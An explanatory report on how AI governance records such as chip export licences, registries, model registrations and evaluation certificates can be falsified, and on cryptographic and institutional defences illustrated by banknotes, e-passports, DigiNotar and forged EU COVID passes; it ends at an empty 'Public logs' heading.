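# Verifying AI Governance Instruments Against Forgery: Chip Registries, Model Registrations and Evaluation Certificates

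## What the instruments are and how one can be false

An AI governance instrument is a record that a rule about artificial intelligence relies on. Examples include export licences for chips, entries in a register of chips or models, and certificates that a model has passed an evaluation. Officials who enforce the rule usually work from the record, because inspecting a foreign data centre or rerunning months of safety tests is slow and often impossible. A false record can therefore defeat the rule without any change to the chip or model.

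The first instrument is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, used to presume that it would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP, a score that combines operations per second with the length of the numbers processed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A successful applicant receives a licence to send such chips to a buyer in China or Macau.

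A chip registry entry would record a chip's serial number, the company that owns it and the building that houses it. No general registry of this kind exists. Malaysia may come close. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, the country's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs.

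A model registration would record that a particular file of weights is, say, version 3 of a particular developer's model. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. An evaluation certificate might record that an auditor tested version 3 on a set of questions about dangerous biology and that its score stayed below an agreed limit.

### A claim, an issuer and a binding

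Each of these records has a claim, an issuer that vouches for it, and a binding that ties it to one object. In the export licence, the claim is a permission, the issuer is BIS, and the binding is a description. The certifications BIS requires from an applicant include performance figures for the type of chip but no serial numbers, so any H200 fits the licence equally well. A chip registry entry would bind more tightly, through the serial number, but the binding would be only as secure as the number's attachment to the chip. An evaluation certificate may be tied to a model only by a product name and a version number, both of which the developer chooses.

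The claim an instrument makes is often narrower than a reader assumes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none of them had shipped by then. Every licence was genuine, but anyone who read the licences as a count of chips in China would have overcounted by nearly that many.

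### Six ways to be false

Tracing an instrument from its making to its use reveals six ways it can be false. The crudest is invention, where the supposed issuer never issued anything. For example, an exporter could write a test certificate in the name of a laboratory that never examined the chips. The forger needs only a rough idea of what a real certificate looks like, and the defence is to ask the laboratory. The BIS rule allows for this check because the applicant must supply the laboratory's name and US address.

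Alteration means changing a genuine instrument after it is issued. The forger must have the document, as the exporter does under the BIS rule. The testing laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, who has the most to gain from changing a figure and who then submits the certificate to BIS. The rule does not require the laboratory to send BIS its own copy or to sign digitally, though BIS does undertake to confirm relevant elements of the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. Invention and alteration are the two kinds of forgery in the strict sense, because in both the instrument appears to come from an issuer that did not issue it in that form.

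Someone can also attach a genuine, unaltered instrument to the wrong object. For example, a developer could have an auditor test one model, then display the certificate beside a different model with the same product name. The auditor would confirm having issued the certificate. The developer only needs control over the label, not access to the auditor. The remedy is to tie the certificate more closely to the model, for example by identifying the exact file of weights.

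An instrument can also be false when the issuer did issue it, and for the right object, but had been deceived or corrupted. BIS gets much of its information about a Chinese buyer from the licence applicant, who has to get it from the buyer. This includes the procedures for screening customers, the physical security of the site and the list of remote users in certain countries. A buyer who conceals a military customer can therefore obtain a real licence on false grounds. The laboratory's certificate has a similar weakness, because the laboratory may test a representative sample that it picks from a batch, and the sample can miss chips that differ from the rest. Giving false input to a genuine check is called spoofing. Bribing an employee of the issuer can also produce a real instrument on false grounds. The defences are independent evidence about the facts and scrutiny of the issuer, including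 the accreditation of auditors.

A genuine instrument can also become false when it expires or is revoked. The EU's AI Act caps the validity of its certificates at four or five years, depending on the type of system, and lets the assessor withdraw one earlier. BIS may revoke a testing laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and may give notice by a letter to an exporter or on its website. Exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another one. A regulator can also abolish a whole class of instrument. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a BIS rule of November 2026 abolished the "validated end-user" authorization for data centres. Any approval letter issued under that programme would still look the same. Someone with a saved copy of an invalid instrument can use it to deceive a checker who doesn't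 look up its current status.

Lastly, an instrument can become false without any dishonesty, because what it describes changes after the day of issue. A developer who retrains a certified model has a certificate for a model that is no longer in use. Chip records can also become outdated. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that under the November rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come to need a new authorization because their use has changed. This happens when companies that are based, or have a parent, in Macau or a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China get access to more than 12 million TPP, about the combined maximum of 750 H100 or H200 chips. A record that the site served no such company would then be false, even though no one had moved a chip or edited the record. Exporters who ship without a licence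 must therefore warn the recipient that such a change requires BIS's approval. The general defence is to repeat the check at intervals or whenever the object changes.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Cryptography helps most directly against forgery. Its basic tool is the hash, a short value computed from a file. The common standard SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Suppose an exporter with a licence for 1,000 chips alters it to read 9,000. In the usual encoding of text, the characters 1 and 9 differ by a single bit, but their hashes are very different. The SHA-256 hash of a file that contains only the character 1 begins 6b86b273, and for the character 9 it begins 19581e27. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical, whether they contain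 a page of text or hundreds of gigabytes of model weights.

A hash printed on the licence would not stop the exporter, who could change the number, compute the new hash and print that instead. The issuer has to add something that only it can produce. A digital signature does this with a pair of keys, a secret one that the issuer keeps and a public one that anyone may have.

The signature method RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, shows the principle with toy numbers. The agency publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps the number 7 secret. Say that the hash of the licence for 1,000 chips, cut down to one digit for the example, is 8. To sign, the agency raises 8 to the power of its secret 7 and takes the remainder after division by 33:

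8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves the remainder 2.

The signature is 2. A customs officer who knows only the public key raises it to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 8, which matches the hash of the licence, so the signature is valid. If the exporter changes 1,000 to 9,000 on the licence, the short hash becomes, say, 9. The old signature still yields 8, so the check fails. A signature of 15 would pass (15³ = 3,375, remainder 9), but calculating it requires the secret 7. Anyone can work out the 7 in this toy version, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to factor.

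A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. To conclude that BIS signed it, the checker also needs reason to believe that the public key belongs to BIS and that nobody has stolen the secret key, since a thief could use it to sign forgeries that pass every mathematical test.

A signature cannot prove that the signed claim is true. If a laboratory measures the wrong chips and signs the result, the signature verifies just as it would for an honest measurement. It also cannot show whether the crate on the dock is the one the laboratory sampled, or whether the issuer revoked the certificate last week. The issuer can narrow some of these gaps by including more in the signed text. An expiry date prevents anyone from quietly extending the certificate. The hash of a weight file ties the certificate to that exact file, although even the smallest retraining then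 breaks the match. Revocation happens after signing, so the checker always has to look it up. A chip is not a file and has no hash, so tying a record to one takes other means.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The US chip licence is the only one in daily use among the instruments this section set out to trace in law. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the case-by-case policy for China and Macau took effect on 15 January 2026. Further licence requirements followed on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says they cover chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are, and most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

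The EU's AI Act provides for more kinds of instrument, but most will apply only later. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, it creates certificates from notified bodies (independent assessors that a member state designates), the CE marking by which a provider declares conformity, and entries in a public EU database. Most stand-alone high-risk systems need only an internal assessment, so the provider acts as its own issuer and the CE marking rests on its word. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

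New York's RAISE Act registers companies, although it is sometimes described as a registration scheme for frontier models. The statute (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) requires a large developer to file its names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The filing has no field that identifies a model or its weights. To keep the record current, the developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. The penalty for false information is $1,000 for each day it stays uncorrected. The state has already opened its portal, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the date by which large developers should register.

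Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act, but does not certify that a given model is safe. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

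| Instrument | Legal basis | What it is about | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for chip exports to China and Macau | Export Control Reform Act; Export Administration Regulations, section 742.6 | A type of chip and a buyer | In force; current policy since 15 January 2026 |
| US licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Export Administration Regulations, section 744.24 | Chips and their use | In force since 19 November 2026, as an interim rule |
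| EU certificate | AI Act, Article 44 | A high-risk AI system | Enacted; high-risk duties start 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| CE marking | AI Act, Article 48 | A high-risk AI system | Enacted; same dates |
| EU database entry | AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 | A stand-alone high-risk AI system and its provider | Enacted; high-risk duties start 2 December 2027 |
| New York disclosure statement | RAISE Act; General Business Law, section 1428 | A developer | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027; portal open |
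| Illinois audit | SB 315 | A developer's compliance | Enacted; audit duty starts 1 January 2028 |
| Location or inventory mechanism for exported chips | Chip Security Act | Advanced chips sent abroad | Proposed; in the defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass |
| General chip registry | None | An individual chip | Proposed only |
| Registration of model weights | None in the US or EU laws above | A file of weights | Proposed only |

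The tightest bindings are all in the bottom rows. Of these, the Chip Security Act is the closest to becoming law. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. US federal controls on model weights, however, have loosened. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule placed the weights of the most advanced models under export control, but the government never enforced that rule, and the November rule removed the control, as Holland & Knight note.

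## How digital records differ from banknotes and paper documents

Banknotes and stamped paper are hard to copy well, but AI governance instruments are increasingly digital files, which anyone can copy perfectly. A signed digital licence therefore needs different defences from a banknote, and some of the habits that protect paper don't work for files.

### How a banknote resists forgery

Central banks make banknotes with materials and processes that are expensive for a forger to reproduce. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010), a study for the Dutch central bank, lists eight production steps for a 50-euro note: paper, foil stripe, three kinds of printing, numbering, finishing and quality control. Together these cost only about seven cents a note, because the printers spread the price of their machines over a very large number of notes. A forger has to buy or imitate the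 same equipment for a much smaller run.

A banknote's watermark forms in the paper mill, where the wet sheet settles into thicker and thinner areas. It can't easily be reproduced by copying or printing, according to the European Central Bank's *The security features of the euro banknotes*. Intaglio printing forces paper into an engraved plate under high pressure and leaves raised ink that a finger can feel. De Heij calls such features internal, because only a security paper mill or printing works can make them, during production. Features from outside suppliers tend to be weaker. The hologram on banknotes, for example, became less secure because the technology spread to makers of postcards and packaging.

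The ECB grades banknote security features by who can check them, and the industry publisher Reconnaissance summarises the grades in *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*. Level 1 is for the public, who can hold a note up to the light to see the watermark or tilt it to check the hologram. Level 2 is for shop staff with simple tools, and for machines. The Bank of Finland's *Recognition of banknotes* mentions magnifying glasses, ultraviolet lamps and infrared devices. Level 3 consists mostly of rare chemicals that only the high-speed sorting machines in cash centres can identify, and level 4 is forensic examination by a central bank or the police. A forged note that satisfies a shopkeeper may still fail at the sorting machine, and the forger may not know what the machine measures.

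Several features together are much harder to reproduce than one. De Heij gives a calculation from the days of the Dutch guilder. If a forger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing any one feature well, and the features are statistically independent, the chance of reproducing three is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

It is generous to assume that the features are independent, though, because a forger who gets hold of the right press can print several of them, and one who controls a whole printing works can attempt nearly all of them. De Heij cites the "super dollars", forged US notes that have circulated since 1989 and apparently came from a real banknote printing works outside the United States. The US government suspects North Korean involvement.

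The euro's defences against counterfeiting work well. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 14 counterfeits per million genuine notes in circulation. The rate peaked at 64 in 2009 and reached its low of 12 in 2021, according to Delano's *554 000 counterfeit euro banknotes found in 2024* (2025). These figures count only detected counterfeits, so they may miss the best ones. Most of the detected notes were crude, with no security features or very poor imitations of them. Some found in Germany bear the word "MovieMoney", according to Bluewin's *Bundesbank* (2026). People accept such notes because they don't look at them. A retailer takes in about 120 notes a day, by de Heij's estimate, and wants to spend less than two seconds on each check.

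Banknotes have two advantages over export licences. First, they repeatedly pass through sorting machines, which lets central banks estimate the rate of forgery. No comparable machine checks every licence. Second, people who receive banknotes have a reason to check them. In Germany, according to Bluewin, whoever accepts a counterfeit note bears the loss. A chip supplier who accepts a false licence still makes a sale, so it has little reason to look closely unless the law punishes careless suppliers.

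Paper licences and certificates rely on the same principle as banknotes, but they have fewer security features and the people who check them have less practice. A cashier knows what a genuine note feels like, whereas a customs officer may see a particular laboratory's certificate once a year and have no genuine example to compare it with.

Paper also gives less protection as copying gets cheaper. The first Dutch banknotes, issued in 1814, had a border of musical type that only one printing house owned. As de Heij explains, a forger needed an engraver as skilled as the man who had cut the type, until photography let forgers transfer a note straight to a printing stone. Modern image printers have had a similar effect. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) warned that cheaper equipment and easier access to materials let professional counterfeiters expand dramatically at minimal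 cost. A perfect copy of a digital file costs practically nothing.

### Genuine by history or by spelling

If an exporter emails a licence file to a supplier, the supplier's copy has the same bits as the exporter's and therefore the same hash. Nobody could tell from the contents which copy came first. Then what does it mean for such a file to be genuine?

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called a work of art autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*), and allographic otherwise. *Are digital images allographic?* (D'Cruz and Magnus, 2014) illustrates the difference with a student who copies two works. Her painted duplicate of Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks* isn't a Hopper, because whether a painting is genuine depends on its history. But when she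 writes out a poem by Ezra Pound, the result is Pound's poem, because a copy of a poem only has to be spelled correctly to be genuine.

Banknotes are autographic even though there are billions of them, because a note is genuine only if it came from the right source. Etchings work the same way, since only prints from Rembrandt's own plate count as originals. A super dollar is therefore counterfeit even if no shopkeeper or bank clerk can see anything wrong with it. Files are allographic, which means that an exact copy is also genuine. D'Cruz and Magnus argue this for digital images, saying that a student who copies all the bits makes a genuine new instance. They defend this view against the philosopher John Zeimbekis, who denies that digital pictures have the strict notation Goodman required. That dispute doesn't affect signed licences, because the signature covers the bits themselves and not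 their appearance on a screen.

But a licence's history also matters, because anyone can type its words, and they have no force unless an agency issued them. D'Cruz and Magnus allow that a work can be both a historical product and a formal structure, and a signed file is a good example. The agency's signature is evidence of the file's history and also part of its spelling, so every exact copy carries that evidence equally well.

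A signed digital file is easier to copy than a watermarked paper licence but harder to alter without detection. A forger may find it hard to reproduce the licence but easy to add a zero to the number on it. Copying the signed file takes a second, but changing a single character invalidates its signature.

Allographic works are vulnerable to plagiarism. A student who passes off Pound's poem as her own commits plagiarism even if she copies the text perfectly. Similarly, a company could display an exact copy of a competitor's certificate and claim that the certificate covers its own model. The signature would still verify, so the signed text should name the holder as well as the certified model.

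### One licence, two suppliers

Perfect copies cause a different problem when an instrument authorises a fixed quantity of something. Suppose an exporter holds a signed licence for 1,000 chips, and two suppliers must each see a licence before releasing any. The exporter sends both the same file. The first supplier verifies the signature, confirms that the licence hasn't expired or been revoked, and delivers 1,000 chips. The second makes the same checks, gets the same results and delivers another 1,000.

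The exporter now has 2,000 chips. Nobody forged or altered the licence, the right company presented it, and the agency granted it on true facts. The exporter committed fraud by buying more chips in total than the licence allowed, and neither copy records that total. This required no special access, only two suppliers who didn't compare sales. A watermarked paper licence would have given some protection, because supplier A could have written "1,000 delivered" on the back of the only original.

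Designers of electronic money call the same problem double spending. A digital coin is a signed number, and its owner can send that number to two shops. David Chaum proposed a remedy in "Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments" (1983). The customer's computer picks a random number for each coin, and the bank signs the number and charges the customer's account. Before a shop hands over goods, it sends the coin to the bank, which checks it against a list of spent coins. A second shop that receives the same coin learns that it is worthless.

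Chaum also wanted to stop the bank from tracing its customers' purchases. The toy RSA keys from the previous section (33 and 3 public, 7 secret) show how he did it. The customer wants a signature on a coin whose hash is 8, without letting the bank see the 8. She picks a secret number, say 2, multiplies 8 by 2³ to get 64, and sends the bank the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of its secret 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 4. She divides 4 by her secret 2 and gets 2, the valid signature on 8. The bank has seen only 31 and 4, so it can't connect the coin with her when a shop sends it in.

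In 1988 Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor removed the need to contact the bank during the sale. Their coins contain several pairs of numbers, and each pair encodes the owner's identity. An owner with the identity 6 (110 in binary) might have the pair 5 and 3 (101 and 011). Comparing the two digit by digit and writing 1 wherever they differ gives 110, but neither number alone reveals the identity. Each shop asks for a randomly chosen number from every pair. If the owner spends the coin twice, the bank can complete at least one pair and identify the owner, unless both shops made the same choices. With 20 pairs, the chance of that is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

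An export agency wants to know who uses its licences, so it does not need the privacy that Chaum's scheme provides. It could still use his list of spent coins by issuing 1,000 signed tokens, one per chip, and crossing off each token when a supplier sends it in. The 1988 method suits licences less well because it identifies the culprit only when the two suppliers' records are compared, and by then all 2,000 chips may have left the country.

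In 2008 Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, dispensed with the bank. Bitcoin's participants keep copies of a public ledger of all payments. They compete to add each new batch of payments, or block, by using computers to search for a number that gives the block a hash below a certain limit. Each block includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old payment means redoing all the work since. If an owner sends the same coin to two shops, only one of the payments can enter the ledger. A cheat could try to replace the latest blocks with a version that omits the first payment, but would have to work faster than everyone else combined. Nakamoto calculated that someone with 10 per cent of the computing power has about a 20 per cent chance of succeeding after one block and less than a 0.1 per cent chance after five.

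Suppliers A and B could use such a ledger if they waited for several blocks before delivering. But Nakamoto wanted to avoid relying on a trusted issuer, and a licence depends on one anyway. A shared ledger makes more sense when several governments want a joint register but none trusts another to run it.

For a single agency, a central register that tracks the remaining allowance is simpler. The register starts with a balance of 1,000 chips for this licence. When supplier A reports an order for 600, the agency's computer subtracts them and confirms the sale, so supplier B can deliver at most 400. The computer has to check and reduce the balance in one step, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both find 1,000 chips available. It also has to verify who is asking, or a competitor could use up the exporter's allowance with fake orders. Even a well-designed register is no help if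 it is offline or if a supplier ships without consulting it. When suppliers do consult it, the signed file becomes little more than a reference number, because only the register holds the balance.

A model certificate needs no such register. It states a finding, such as that version 3 scored below an agreed limit, and relying on that finding doesn't use it up. The developer can post the certificate online for thousands of customers to download and check. Copying is harmless as long as the certificate stays bound to the model it describes, for example through the hash of the weight file.

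### Passports, chips and model weights

An entry in a chip registry is a digital record that refers to a physical object. Any number of people may have a copy of the entry, but only one chip should match it. Electronic passports have the same requirement, so their designers combined a signed file with an object that is hard to copy.

An electronic passport contains a chip with the holder's details and photograph. Under the standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, the issuing state signs hashes of these data. A reader at the border recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, so it detects any change to the name or photograph. This check doesn't detect a clone, because an exact copy of the data and signature on another chip also passes. The security consultant Lukas Grunwald demonstrated this in 2006 by copying the data from a German passport.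 His clone still carried the original photograph, which makes it less useful to an impostor who looks nothing like the holder.

To make clones detectable, the issuing state can put a secret key in a protected part of the chip and include the matching public key in the signed data. The chip calculates with the secret key but never outputs it. The reader sends the chip a random number to sign. With the toy keys, it might send 5. The chip raises 5 to the power of its secret 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14. The reader calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves the remainder 5 when divided by 33, matching the number it sent. A clone has the public numbers 33 and 3 but not the secret 7, and it can't reuse an answer recorded at an earlier border crossing because the reader sends a new number each time. To make a working clone, a forger would have to extract the key from the chip's hardware.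 The standard leaves this second check optional, so it protects only where the issuing state has provided the key and the border post runs the check.

AI chips can hold a key in the same way. A registry could record each chip's public key, and an inspector could then challenge the chip instead of trusting the serial number printed on it. A chip with only a copied registry entry or a fake label would fail that test. A correct answer shows that the genuine chip responded, but that chip may not be the one on the inspector's table, because someone could relay the challenge to a chip elsewhere. Some proposals use physical traits of individual chips instead of a stored key or alongside it.

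Model weights can't hold a secret that distinguishes the original from a copy, because anyone who copies the file also copies any secret the developer has hidden in it. The copy also gives the same response as the original to any test question. The server that runs the model can hold a key, but that key identifies the server and isn't copied with the weights. A regulator may be able to establish that a system runs a registered model, but can't tell from the weights whether they are the authorised copy or a stolen one. It also can't limit a model to ten copies, as it can limit an exporter to 1,000 chips, unless it controls the hardware the copies run on.

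Physics does prevent one kind of information, an unknown quantum state, from being copied. The physicist Stephen Wiesner used this to design an unforgeable banknote in "Conjugate Coding", which he wrote around 1970 and published in 1983. Each note would have a serial number and a row of trapped photons (particles of light). The bank would give each photon one of four polarisations (vertical, horizontal or one of two diagonals) and keep a secret list of its choices. A forger can't duplicate the photons without measuring them, and measuring each one requires choosing between an upright and a diagonal test. The wrong choice gives a random result and destroys the original state. Abel Molina, Thomas Vidick and John Watrous proved in 2012 that a forger who starts with one genuine note has at most a (3/4)ⁿ chance of getting two past the bank, where n is the number of photons. That is about 1 in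 315 for 20 photons and 1 in 3 trillion for 100. In Wiesner's design, only the bank can check a note, because only the bank has the list. Nobody can yet store such photons long enough to use them as money.

### When the defence fails

A forger with a stolen banknote press still needs paper and ink for every note, and has to pass each note to someone who might look at it. A thief with an agency's signing key faces neither constraint. He can produce a million licences in the time it takes to print a sheet of banknotes, and inspecting them cannot reveal the forgery because they have every property of genuine licences. The agency can detect them only by comparing them with its own list of what it issued, or by noticing that more chips have shipped than it licensed.

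Recalling a compromised series of banknotes is slow. The Dutch central bank ordered a new series with a different watermark as soon as forgeries appeared in 1836, but modern notes take much longer to replace. The project for the second series of euro notes began in 2003, and the first of them was still a few years away when de Heij wrote in 2010. An agency can revoke a stolen signing key within hours, but this also casts doubt on every genuine licence signed with it, because the thief can backdate forgeries. The agency then has to sign the genuine licences again with a new key.

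| | Banknote | Paper licence or certificate | Signed file | Chip with its own secret key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first forgery | High for a good copy, low for a crude one | Usually low: a sample, a scanner and a printer | The cost of stealing the issuer's key | The cost of extracting the chip's key |
| Cost of the thousandth forgery | Materials, and the risk of passing another note | A sheet of paper | Practically nothing | Little for another clone of the same chip; a new extraction to clone a different one |
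| Who can check | The public, shops and machines; central banks for hidden features | Mainly the issuer | Anyone with the public key; double use needs a shared record | Anyone with the public key who can communicate with the chip |
| How failure is noticed | Sorting machines and cashiers find notes that differ from genuine ones | The issuer denies having issued it | The issuer's list lacks the record, or the totals don't add up | One identity turns up in two places |
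| How a compromised series is recalled | A new series, over several years | A new form and a warning to checkers | Revocation of the key, then new signatures on all genuine records | Revocation of the chip's entry; the chip may need replacing |

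## How an issuer is checked

Suppose a German hospital is buying an AI system that reads X-rays. The supplier emails it a digitally signed certificate from a foreign assessor that nobody at the hospital has heard of. Even if the signature is valid, the hospital still has to find out who holds the secret key that made it, whether the certificate is still in force, and whether the assessor is authorized to certify medical software.

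### From the signature to the root

The AI Act doesn't require digital signatures for its certificates, so the example is partly hypothetical. But web browsers make almost the same checks whenever they open a secure page, and a regulator could copy the arrangement.

The hospital's computer begins by checking the signature against the assessor's public key. If that check fails, the hospital can stop there.

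A successful check proves little unless the hospital knows whose public key it used. A dishonest supplier could generate a pair of keys in a second, sign a certificate and pass off the public key as the assessor's. The file therefore includes a second certificate, in which a national authority links the public key to the assessor's name. The authority signs this certificate with its own key, and a third certificate, from an EU office, links that key to the authority. The chain ends at a root, a public key that the computer already holds and accepts without proof. On the web, the makers of browsers and operating systems choose the roots, which number more than a hundred. Most of the companies behind those roots can certify any website, so one careless company puts every site at risk.

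The assessor shouldn't be able to certify other assessors, so each certificate in the chain records whether its holder may issue more. In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike found that Internet Explorer ignored this entry, which meant the owner of any certified website could have issued a certificate for a bank.

The computer then compares the dates on every certificate in the chain with its own clock. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a false certificate that nobody discovers. In 2025 browser makers and web issuers agreed to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and to 47 in March 2029. Certificates under the AI Act can last up to four or five years, so they depend more on revocation.

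An issuer can announce revocations by publishing a signed list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates, or by running a server that reports the status of individual certificates under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Browsers have often accepted a certificate when the server didn't reply, because otherwise a fault at one issuer would make thousands of websites unreachable. Someone who controls the victim's connection can exploit this by blocking the reply. The hospital doesn't need to accept a certificate without a reply, because it can wait a day for one before spending its money.

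The last check is whether the assessor is authorised to certify this kind of product. A laboratory authorised to certify only toys should not certify X-ray software, even if its signature is valid. If the national authority lists the permitted kinds of product in the assessor's certificate, the computer can check this too. Otherwise someone at the hospital has to look it up.

### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and produced false certificates that passed all the standard checks. Browsers all over the world accepted DigiNotar's certificates, and the company also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip*. The intruder got into the company's web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held its certificate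 servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module, which staff activated with smartcards. Such a module is supposed to stop anyone from copying the keys, but the intruder could use them without copying them, because some were already active and anyone who controlled the servers could send the module a certificate to sign.

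The investigators identified 531 false certificates covering 53 site names and warned that the list was incomplete. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists Google and Skype among the names.

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the records in its back office. The test was out of order when the intrusion began. Staff fixed it on 19 July, and it immediately reported a mismatch. The company revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. As ENISA complained, the company did not promptly tell its customers or the government.

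DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate, which covered every address ending in google.com. An attacker used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, and may have read their mail and collected their passwords. The victims' browsers queried DigiNotar's status server about the certificate, but the server didn't flag it because DigiNotar couldn't revoke a certificate it didn't know existed. The SANS Internet Storm Center dates these queries from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted queries from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran.

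The fraud came to light because Google's browser, Chrome, checked certificates for Google's own sites more strictly than the standard required. This practice, called pinning, protected only some sites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. If the attacker had impersonated a site without pinning, the fraud might have continued for much longer.

On 1 September DigiNotar followed the investigators' advice and reversed the logic of its status server so that it approved only certificates on a list of known genuine ones. Any registry of AI licences or certificates could work this way from the start. Anyone checking a document would then learn whether the issuer has a record of it, which is a stronger assurance than the absence of complaints.

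The Dutch government renounced its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Nobody could sort the genuine certificates from the false ones, because the company had kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. The software may also have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. All of DigiNotar's government certificates therefore had to be withdrawn, although some for the Dutch tax administration stayed in use longer than most because the administration added safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. If an intruder took control of an export agency's signing system, the agency would face the same choice between cancelling every genuine licence and tolerating some forgeries.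 It would be better off if it kept a record of each signature on a machine that the signing server couldn't alter.

### Valid COVID passes for Adolf Hitler

The EU Digital COVID Certificate of 2021 was a QR code containing a person's name, date of birth and vaccination, test or recovery record. Each participating country signed its certificates with its own keys. A border guard or waiter scanned the code with an app that held the matching public keys.

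In late October 2021, Covid pass codes appeared online for Adolf Hitler, SpongeBob SquarePants and "Joe Mama". Kaspersky's *Forged Green Pass from the Internet* reports that the Hitler code passed the app's check. The code was apparently a sales sample. Republika, a Macedonian news site, reports that the Dutch broadcaster RTL contacted someone offering passes on a hacker forum for €300. To prove he could deliver, he made a French pass for Adolf Hitler, with a birth date of 1 January 1900. He said he could issue only French and Polish codes, but The Irish Times' *Covid pass for double-jabbed ‘Adolf Hitler’ subject of Dutch inquiry* points out that a code that worked in one EU country worked in all 27.

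Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* reports that several real keys had signed the absurd certificates, mostly North Macedonia's (the country took part without being an EU member) but also France's and Poland's. The failure therefore lay with the issuers, who had lost control over what their keys signed, and not with the signature method or the app.

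It was less clear how they lost it. The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes* reports that forum users claimed to have the secret keys themselves. That is weak evidence that keys were stolen, because a valid pass shows only that its maker could get it signed, and a clinic employee's password or an unprotected page of the issuing system would have been enough for that. The Connexion also reports that the breach was thought to have begun in North Macedonia, and Republika says attacks on the certification service were to blame. Such attacks fit misuse of the issuing system at least as well as theft of keys.

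If a thief has the key, the country must withdraw it and re-sign every genuine pass, perhaps millions of them. If someone misused the issuing system instead, the country can close the gap and block the false passes one by one, provided it knows which they are.

A stricter app could have caught some of the fakes. Educated Guesswork notes that some certificates claimed to come from one country but were signed with another country's key. An app with a list of which country owns each key can reject a supposedly French pass with a Macedonian signature, because North Macedonia's key was genuine but the country had no authority to sign for France. This check would not have caught a fake French pass signed with a French key. The fakes that attracted attention had absurd names, but a customer who paid €300 would have wanted a pass in his own name, which would have matched his identity card.

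### Public logs

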